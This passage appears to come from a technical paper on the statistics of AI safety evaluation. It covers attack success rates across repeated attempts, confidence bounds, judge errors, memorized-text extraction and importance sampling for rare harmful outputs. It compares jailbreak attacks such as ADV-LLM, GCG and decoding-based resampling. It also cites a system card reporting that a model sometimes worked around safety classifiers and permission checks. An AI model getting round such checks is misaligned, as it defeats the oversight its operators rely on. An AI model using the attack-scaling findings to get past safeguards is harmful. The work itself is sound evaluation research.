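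The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the ADV-LLM attack succeeded more often on a single attempt than text augmentation did, at about 27% versus 15% according to the fitted distributions. Text augmentation had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, so repeating it helps less. A developer who tested defenses only against ADV-LLM, because it did better on a single attempt, would miss the attack that is stronger at 1,000 attempts.

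### Why a claim needs a threshold or a budget

At its extreme, this view would count any harmful response that a model could produce. But without cut-offs, every text within the length limit has some probability above zero. Even a program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ chance of writing a particular set of weapon instructions 100 tokens long. Every model would fail this standard along with the random program, so it could not help anyone choose between models.

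The same problem arises in the dispute over reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's capability boundary as the problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. Without cut-offs, that would include any problem whose answer fits within the length limit. Their comparison is informative only because they use a practical budget of 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that random tokens would form a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they base their argument on budgets of 128 to 1,024.

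Cut-offs make some responses impossible, but they do not provide a useful boundary. In the toy model, top-k sampling rules out all responses ending in "yes" at k = 2 but allows them at k = 3. A response can also pass every cut-off and still be too rare to matter, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

A workable claim therefore limits the probability p of the behavior on each attempt or specifies how many attempts it covers. If the chance of the behavior occurring at least once in N independent attempts must stay below a small number d, then p must stay below about d / N. For a 1% chance in 1,000 attempts, the limit on p is about 1 in 100,000.

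The number of attempts a claim covers should reflect what attackers can afford. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that evaluations often treat sampling as an afterthought and should consider the worst harm an attacker could achieve with given resources. If a response costs a tenth of a cent, a million attempts cost $1,000, although a provider can make repeated attempts harder by suspending accounts that keep sending harmful requests. For a harm that is catastrophic if it happens once, the claim should also cover everyone who might try. A thousand people with 1,000 attempts each make a million attempts, and keeping the overall risk below 1% would then require a probability per attempt below about 1 in 100 million. For insults or invented facts, where the harm grows with the number of cases, the rate in deployment is more informative than the chance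 of at least one case.

Repeated attempts are also more useful to a person who can recognize a success. Someone looking for a working program can run all 1,000 candidates and keep the one that passes. But someone who asks for dangerous technical instructions and receives one correct version among 999 plausible but wrong ones may be unable to tell which one is correct. ASR@1000 would count that request as a success, even if the attacker would probably choose a version that does not work.

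## How many samples a safety claim needs

To support a claim that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per attempt, an evaluator needs about 300,000 responses without a single failure. A red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, may report finding no failures after a few hundred attempts, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the team chose its attempts. The calculation is simplest when the attempts are independent random samples, either many responses to one prompt or one response to each of many randomly drawn prompts.

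### A test that finds no failures

If p is again the behavior probability, n responses all avoid the behavior with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about −ln(0.05), or 3.0. The bound is therefore about 3/n at 95% confidence and about 4.6/n at 99%, the level that Scholten and colleagues use.

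| Responses, none of them failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| about 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| about 3 million | 1 in a million |

Even a model that never misbehaves would get a bound of 3% from 100 responses.

A model that meets the target can still fail the test. Suppose a developer wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and plans 30,000 responses. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the test will produce no failures only 22% of the time. One failure raises the 95% upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300 here. The developer cannot keep sampling until the bound is low enough, because the 95% guarantee assumes that the stopping point did not depend on the results.

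Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks during internal use, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". Because the monitoring found cases, 30,000 completions would not be enough to support that figure as a bound on future use. If it found three, the bound would require about 78,000 independent completions, and more if the monitor missed any cases.

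### Intervals for small tests

Many evaluators report an average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, an interval that relies on the central limit theorem. For a failure rate, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures and n is the number of samples. If the sample contains no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Position* (2025). They advise against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples.

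In their simulations, true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much worse for rare failures. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 90% of 100-response tests contain no failures and give an interval of exactly zero, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate less than 10% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts the estimate for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally plausible. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide on average. After 100 clean responses, the upper ends of the three intervals are 3.7%, 3.6% and 3.6%, so the choice among them matters little. All three exceed 3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

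Small samples also appear in system cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%, and it should be wider if teammates influenced each other's answers.

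### The chance of detecting a problem

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If a behavior has probability 0.1%, a test of 100 samples has only 9.5% power, the chance that the behavior appears at least once. Raising the power to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

Comparing two models usually takes more. To tell failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the evaluator needs about this many responses from each model:

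n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally safe models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 responses per model, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Either test should produce about 23 failures from the safer model and about 46 from the other. With only 500 responses per model, a test would detect the difference between 1% and 2% about a quarter of the time. A developer who reports "no significant increase" after such a test has little evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one.

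Miller gave formulas for planning evaluations this way in 2024, and official guidance has since adopted the idea. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions. But it mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, the areas where claims about rare harm most need such guidance.

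### Many responses to few prompts

The sample sizes above assume independent responses. If a model misbehaves on one response to a prompt, it is more likely to misbehave on another response to the same prompt than on a response to a new one. Let r now stand for the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. With K responses per prompt, the variance of the estimated deployment rate is larger than for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

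design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × r

Suppose an evaluator takes 300 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation r between responses to the same prompt is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the 30,000 responses give about as much information as 970 independent ones. More responses to these prompts could not raise that number above 100/0.1 = 1,000.

If none of the 30,000 responses is a failure, the bound on the deployment rate depends heavily on r.

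| Correlation r | Equivalent independent responses | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | about 970 | about 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate r, because all the verdicts are the same. Unless the evaluator has other evidence about r, only the 3% bound is safe. It allows for a model that always fails on some prompts and never on the rest, in which case responses after the first to each prompt add no information.

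In the earlier example of a model that misbehaves 10% of the time on 1% of prompts, r is about 0.1. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none that trigger the misbehavior. An evaluator who then treated the 30,000 clean responses as independent would report an upper bound of 0.01%, although the deployment rate is 0.1%.

The repeated responses do support a narrower claim about how failures are distributed across prompts. If a prompt has at least a 1% chance of producing the behavior, 300 responses will include it at least once about 95% of the time. If the behavior never appears in 300 responses to each of 100 random prompts, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of prompts have a 1% or higher chance of producing it.

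*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

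NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which separately estimate how much results vary between questions and across repeated answers to the same question. In one comparison, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of formal logic problems. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated answers to each question, but their results varied more between questions. Repeating the table problems would therefore add less information about performance on new questions than repeating the logic problems would.

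The design effect also applies to related prompts. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, or nine pairs per topic. If results on the same topic had a correlation of 0.1, the test would give about as much information as 750 independent pairs for a claim about political topics in general.

### Errors by the judge

Even an unlimited number of independent prompts would not remove the judge's errors. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of its responses, and the judge catches every case but also flags 0.1% of harmless responses. In 100,000 responses, it would flag about 10 real failures and 100 harmless responses, so about 10 of every 11 flagged responses would be harmless. A model that never misbehaved would still have a recorded failure rate of about 0.1%, and a larger test would only measure that rate more precisely.

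For rare behavior, the simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged responses, since there are only about 110 here. This does not reveal the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

When there are too many flagged responses to read, the evaluator can correct the rate using the judge's measured errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

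corrected rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the share of responses that the judge flags, s is the share of real failures it flags, and f is the share of harmless responses it flags. The evaluator estimates s and f from responses that people have labeled. In the example, q is 0.11%, s is 100% and f is 0.1%, which gives the true rate of 0.01%.

The corrected rate is uncertain because all three inputs are. If people have labeled m₀ harmless responses and m₁ failures, and θ is the corrected rate, its variance is approximately

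[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The middle term makes the corrected rate imprecise when failures are rare. With 1,000 labeled harmless responses, the uncertainty about f alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true rate. Reducing the standard error to half the true rate would take about 400,000 labels. The correction is therefore much more useful for common failures than for rare ones.

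The formula also becomes unstable when s is close to f, meaning that the judge flags harmless responses almost as often as real failures, because it divides by s − f. If s − f is 0.1, the formula multiplies any error in q by ten. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes reporting this difference, known as Youden's J, before relying on a corrected result.

The same judge can have a different J for each model it evaluates. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from a public benchmark. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. Labeling answers from only one model and applying the resulting error rates to both requires fewer labels, but it can reverse a comparison. On the biology questions, one such correction ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.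 Evaluators who compare models should measure the judge's errors on each one.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Published attack success rates often differ in more than the judge used to score them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities.

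A comparison by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own attack, which varied only the decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, which modifies the prompt. But for their own attack they drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the two percentages do not show which attack is better on equal terms.

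Chouldechova and colleagues reran the decoding experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. They then sent 160 unmodified requests to the 7B model 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with a different judge, the best of 17 specialized attacks had reached 88% on that model. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who presents a new attack that uses many attempts should show that it beats plain resampling.

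Two attack success rates can count attempts in the same way and still fail the second condition, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. Suppose two systems both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. It flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones from system A, and 90% and 30% from system B. The expected measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B, although the systems are equally safe. In a published example that the paper cites, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

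The requests themselves may not measure harm either. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests from the earlier study that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

### Red-teaming as a search

Red-teamers can reply that most of these calculations do not apply to them, because they are searching for failures rather than estimating how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this when red-teaming serves as an "existence proof". A tester who suspects a weakness may trigger it within a few attempts, even if a random sample of traffic would probably miss it. Requiring a large random sample would make the search slower and probably less effective.

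The reply is convincing when the team has found a failure. One correctly judged example shows that the model can produce the behavior, regardless of the test's statistical power, but it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs.

A search for failures that finds none supports a much weaker claim than a random sample with no failures. The Anthropic system card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1. This can be informative if the testers were skilled and had enough time, but it can't be converted into a probability with the 3/n rule, because testers adapt their attempts. They may also learn more from trying ten different ideas than from trying a thousand variations on one bad idea.

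Evaluators could still use the rule by counting whole searches instead of attempts. Suppose ten teams, chosen at random from a pool of similar teams, search independently and all find nothing. The 95% upper bound on the chance that another team from the pool would succeed is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Evaluators could also test a team's search by planting known weaknesses in a model. If the team finds all 20 weaknesses in a randomly chosen set, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing another of the same kind is 14%. Neither bound applies to attackers with better methods or to weaknesses unlike the planted ones.

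A red team that reports a success rate, or ranks two models by their rates, is making a statistical claim. The team needs a defined set of requests, the same number of attempts for each model, a judge with known error rates, and enough independent samples to support the difference it reports.

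## What can be computed exactly, and what it costs

An evaluator who samples responses at random needs about three billion without a failure to show that the probability of failure is below one in a billion. Someone with access to the model's next-token probabilities can sometimes calculate the probability instead. Calculating the probability of one given text takes little compute. But the probability of a behavior is a sum over every text that shows it, and that sum is usually infeasible to compute.

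### One text or all of them

Scoring a response takes less work than generating it. Generating 50 tokens takes 50 runs of the model, called forward passes, but scoring 50 existing tokens takes only one, on the prompt and response together. That run gives the next-token probabilities at every position. The software applies the decoding settings, looks up the probability of each response token, and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the probability that a response begins with these 50 tokens. Multiplying it by the probability that the end marker comes next gives the probability of the complete response.

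To compute a behavior's exact probability, the evaluator would have to score every text that the judge might flag and add up the probabilities of those it does flag. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²⁵ texts of five tokens. One pass on a four-token text gives the probabilities of all 128,000 possible fifth tokens, but scoring them all still takes 2.7 × 10²⁰ passes, or about 8.5 million years at a million passes a second. The sum is easy only when the judge needs very little text. If the judge reads just the first token, as in a multiple-choice test, one pass gives the exact probability.

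No known method efficiently computes the exact behavior probability for every model and judge. If a model writes n random bits and the judge flags the strings that satisfy a certain logical formula, the behavior probability is the number of satisfying strings divided by 2ⁿ. Counting those strings is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and no known algorithm does that efficiently for all formulas. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves a related result about generating text that meets a constraint. Without a way to check unfinished texts, the number of queries to the model can grow exponentially with length, even if the constraint is only that a string contain an even number of ones. In the proof, one special prefix is hidden among exponentially many, and an algorithm can only find it by trying them.

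These are worst cases, and exact computation may be much easier for particular models and judges. They also don't rule out approximate answers. In the example with random bits, 1,000 samples would estimate the share of satisfying strings to within about three percentage points.

### Memorized passages

Sometimes an evaluator does care about one exact text, such as a phone number or a page of a novel that the model saw in training. The standard test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The evaluator gives the model the prefix and checks whether the greedy response matches the suffix. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with the exact probability of the suffix. If that probability is s, solving the formula for at least one occurrence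 gives the number of attempts needed to see the suffix with probability c:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s)

Suppose the model gives each of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding returns the suffix every time. A sampled response contains it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a user would need about 580 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The greedy test can also miss a passage that users would see often. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the 37th token of the suffix was the model's second most likely token, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage at that point. Sampling still reproduced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, because every other token was the most likely one.

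To check the formula, the researchers drew 1,000 responses for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. They then scored 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, using top-k sampling with k = 40. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails from the model with 2.8 billion parameters. With enough attempts, sampling could extract up to 9.04%. The rate levels off there because a suffix has probability zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40. The greedy figure was too high for a user with only a few attempts, because it took more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3% of the emails had at least an even chance of appearing.

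The choice of measure also affected which model looked worse. Pythia 1B leaked more emails than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling, regardless of the number of attempts.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 models. They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and measured the share of each book's characters that fell within an extracted suffix.

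A short novel such as *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 windows, each of which takes one pass. To have a 95% chance of seeing a suffix with a probability of 0.1%, sampling would take about 3,000 responses per window, or 81 million for the book. Even with the one-pass method, the full study took 394 days of GPU time.

Most models had memorized little of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but the share varied widely between books. For the first *Harry Potter* book, extracted suffixes covered about 96% of the text, and suffixes with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 0.38%.

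Each window starts with 50 correct tokens, so high coverage does not mean that the model would recite the book in one response. Cooper and colleagues tested that separately by giving the model the first few words of *Harry Potter* and using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With small interventions at the ends of chapters, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

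A high probability is not always evidence of memorization, since a capable model can guess a predictable ending. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text written after the model was trained. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of ten-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training data and about 1.84% of those from newer articles, so predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

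For each book, the memorization threshold was the probability of the most likely suffix in a later book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book lay in suffixes with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reach the same chance, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second.

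The two percentages measure different things. A court may want to know whether the model contains a copy of the book, and an exact probability of 10⁻¹⁸ can be strong evidence of that, even though a user will almost certainly never see such a suffix in a sampled response. "Exact" means only that there is no sampling error. Rounding error still affects products this small, so the researchers rounded each threshold up to the next power of ten.

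### Near copies

A response that differs from the original by one comma doesn't count as an exact copy. Including such near-copies again requires summing probabilities over many texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix by at most two substitutions. Sampling avoids listing them, but reliably estimating a total probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 responses per passage.

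Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model outputs a near-verbatim copy of a text, using about as much compute as generating 20 responses. Their beam search keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and extends each with the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows. It ends with up to 800 texts and their exact probabilities. The lower bound is the total probability of the texts within five token edits of the original.

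The method works because a text with a probability of at least 0.1% must stay close to the model's top choices. Any token other than the top choice has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would bring the text's probability to at most 0.5¹⁰, just under 0.1%, so the text can contain no more than nine. The search may miss texts below 0.1%, and many of these could add up to a larger total. In one passage where the researchers could compare the two methods, the lower bound was 89.4% of an estimate from sampling.

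The table shows what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages was extracted from OLMo 2 32B. The second row counts passages with a total probability of at least 0.1%.

| Method | Exact copies | Copies with up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy response | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Calculated probability | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Exact scoring can miss a passage that a model can reproduce with small changes. For 1,289 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B assigned the exact copy a probability of zero but assigned near copies at least 0.1% in total. For one passage, the only difference between the original and a version with a probability of 77.7% was an extra space after a dash.

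### How far a search can go

Near copies are easy to search for because the evaluator already has the original text. For a behavior such as giving dangerous advice, there may be no such text, so the search has to start from an empty response.

Response probabilities sum to one, so at most 1/t responses can have a probability of t or more. A prefix is at least as probable as any response that begins with it, so a search can find all of these responses by extending prefixes one token at a time and dropping any whose probability falls below t. Each response has only one prefix of a given length, so at most 1/t prefixes survive at each length. Extending a prefix takes one forward pass, so the search needs at most L/t passes for responses of up to L tokens, which is 32,000 for L = 32 and t = 0.001.

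*BEAVER* always extends the most probable unfinished prefix, and proves that no other order reaches a given t in fewer passes. At any point, the total probability of the flagged responses found so far is a lower bound on the behavior probability. Adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives an upper bound.

The developers tested five open models on 300 prompts that combined requests likely to produce toxic text with adversarial instructions. They limited responses to 32 tokens, set t to 0.001 and allowed up to 2,500 passes per prompt, which took about two minutes. The lower and upper bounds on the probability of a toxic response averaged 68% and 97% for Gemma 3 12B, and 9% and 32% for Qwen3 4B. These bounds are tight enough to distinguish the two models but far too wide to show that a typical prompt has a failure probability below 1%.

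*BEAVER* reports that its search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on this task as a sampling method did, where "risky" means more than a 10% chance of a toxic response. That sampling method only added up the probabilities of the distinct texts it had drawn, and did not use ordinary statistical inference, which is much more efficient here. For example, if 10 of 30 responses are toxic, the 95% lower confidence bound is about 19%, and generating those responses takes at most 960 passes. BEAVER averaged about 450 to 600 passes on four of the five models. Its main advantage over a well-analyzed sample is therefore the certainty of its bounds, more than the number of passes it saves.

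The search can't find typical long responses. Suppose the log-probability of each token averages −0.5, using natural logarithms, so that a typical token has a probability of about 0.61. A response of 500 such tokens has a probability of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With t at 0.001, the search would drop it after 14 tokens. Lowering t far enough to keep it would make the limit of L/t passes too large to be useful. The search will find a memorized text of the same length if each token has a probability of 0.99, because the whole text then has a probability of about 0.7%, which is above t.

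A model could therefore give dangerous advice in 30% of its responses, worded differently each time, without the search completing any of them. A sample of 30 responses would contain about nine dangerous ones. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) poses the related problem of deciding whether any response that counts as a jailbreak has a probability above a threshold that falls as responses get longer. The falling threshold allows long responses to qualify, but the number of candidates can then grow exponentially. Finding such a response settles the question, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

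### Tokenization, hidden reasoning and access

Even a single text can often be split into tokens in many ways. A model might write "yes" as one token or as "y" followed by "es", and the user would see the same word. If every fragment of a ten-letter word were in the vocabulary, there would be 512 ways to split it. The word's probability is the sum over all of these splits, but scoring software normally counts only the standard one, which gives a lower bound. This bound is probably close to the total in most cases, because models are trained mainly on text split in the standard way, but an evaluator can't assume so for unusual strings such as passwords.

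Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer that the user sees. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then a sum over all possible chains c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

One pass gives the second factor for one chain, but there are too many chains to list, so the evaluator can sample some and calculate this factor for each. BEAVER did this with two reasoning models, drawing 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounding the probability of an unsafe answer after each chain. In some chains from the programming task, the model drafted code that passed the security check. After 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code, a risk that reading the reasoning alone would not have revealed.

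Averaging the calculated probabilities over randomly sampled reasoning chains gives an unbiased estimate of the behavior probability. This estimate is at least as precise as drawing one answer per chain and counting the flagged answers, because it removes the randomness in the final answer. The randomness in the reasoning remains, so if only one chain in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer, a sample of 50 chains will almost certainly include no such chain.

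All of these calculations need log-probabilities for texts that the evaluator chooses, and commercial interfaces often withhold them. Log-probabilities for only the tokens the model has just generated are not enough, because the evaluator may want to score a text the model has never produced. *BEAVER* therefore limits its method to models with public weights and to companies checking their own models. An outside evaluator of a closed model has to rely on samples or ask the company to do the calculation.

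### What the probabilities mean after training

An evaluator can calculate a probability correctly and still misread it. Wagner and Abend argue that different stages of training give a model's probabilities different meanings. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, so it should complete "The coin landed on" with "heads" as often as writers do. That may be more than 60% of the time, because people tend to write about heads. Later training rewards good answers, so a model asked to predict the next toss should say "heads" every time, which gives it the best chance of being right. Neither probability reliably gives the coin's actual 60%, so Wagner and Abend suggest asking the model to state that number.

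The probability that a model generates an answer is not a measure of its confidence in that answer. If a model's confidence in a date of birth is 60% and it has no better candidate, it should still give that date every time. Real models only approximate this, partly because training on human preferences usually penalizes moving far from the pretrained distribution. Wagner and Abend criticize several studies for treating the difference between generation probability and confidence as a defect in the model.

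Their argument is a reason for caution about applying a result from one stage of training to another, but it does not undermine behavior probabilities, which describe how often something happens, not how strongly a model believes it. The caution applies to the book study, which used models that continue a text, not chat assistants. A suffix with a probability of 40% in such a model could be much less or more likely in an assistant built from it, so a company that serves the assistant has to repeat the calculation.

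### Why risk is easier to prove than safety

An evaluator can prove that a behavior has at least a certain probability by finding enough flagged texts and adding up their probabilities. Proving that it has at most a certain probability takes more work, because the evaluator has to account for nearly everything else the model might write.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a certain prompt can make its model reveal a password. One pass through the model gives the probability that the response begins with the password in its standard tokens, even if that probability is 10⁻¹². But the model might first write "Sure, the password is" or one of many other openings. The company can compute the password's probability after each of a hundred likely openings, multiply it by the probability of that opening, and add up the products. If no opening is the start of another, the sum is a lower bound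 on the probability of a leak. An upper bound must also cover every other opening, which normally requires sampling.

Exact calculation can prove that a model is very unlikely to respond unsafely to a prompt if it nearly always gives the same safe response. If the model gives one fixed refusal, including the end marker, with probability 0.9995, a single pass is enough to show that all other responses together have a probability of at most 0.05%. With sampling, an evaluator would need about 6,000 responses without a failure to support the same bound at 95% confidence. If the model words its refusals in thousands of ways, the evaluator would have to find and score enough of them to reach the same total probability.

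Most safety claims concern long and varied responses, so evaluators have to estimate the probability of a behavior instead of computing it exactly. Ordinary sampling is enough if the behavior is common. But if it is rare and spread over many wordings, a search will find too little of it and a random sample of practical size may contain none, so some evaluators use importance sampling.

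## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

An evaluator can use importance sampling to study a rare behavior in a target model by sampling from a proposal model that shows the behavior more often. The judge marks the failures among the proposal model's responses, and the evaluator weights each failure to correct for how much more often the proposal model produces it than the target model does.

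### Reweighting another model's responses

For a given prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives the response y, and let Q(y) be the same probability for the proposal model. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge flags y and 0 otherwise. The behavior probability p is the total probability of the flagged responses under the target model. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

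p = Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The sum on the right is an average over responses drawn from the proposal model. The evaluator can therefore draw n responses y₁ to y_n from that model and calculate

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

If the proposal model writes a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the target does, each sample of that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal model can produce every flagged response that the target can. P has to be calculated under the target's decoding settings, so a response with one token outside a top-p cut-off gets a weight of zero.

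Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ and the evaluator can sample 500 responses. Plain sampling from the target would produce 0.05 failures on average, and none in about 95% of tests. A proposal model that misbehaves in 20% of its responses would produce about 100 failures. If all failures have the same weight, that weight must be 10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 0.0005, so 100 failures give an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 10⁻⁴. The number of failures has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 9, so the estimate has a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million responses to reach the same precision.

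False alarms by the judge can make this estimate far too high. The target gives harmless responses slightly more often than the proposal model does, so their average weight is about 1.25. Wrongly flagging one harmless response of average weight would add 1.25 / 500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true probability. An evaluator should therefore read the flagged responses with the largest weights.

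### Unequal weights in long responses

In practice the weights are never all equal. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models build up over a long response. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate this effect from the effect of having few failures:

(standard error / p)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

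Here r is the share of the proposal model's responses that the judge flags, and D is the variance of the flagged responses' weights divided by the square of their mean. If the weights are all equal, D is zero and the formula gives the 9% in the example.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures the same problem. It is the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative. If 99 responses have weight 1 and another has weight 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because a single response contributes about half of the total weight.

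The next table shows the results of both formulas for the example, assuming that each token's ratio is about 5% too high or too low, at random.

| Length of response | Effective sample size of 1,000 flagged responses | Standard error with 500 samples, as a share of p |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, equal weights | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 tokens | 780 | 10% |
| 500 tokens | 290 | 18% |
| 2,000 tokens | 7 | 121% |

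A proposal model that misbehaves more often is therefore not always better. If its failures use wordings that the target model would rarely produce, r rises, but D may rise faster.

### A proposal model that refuses less often

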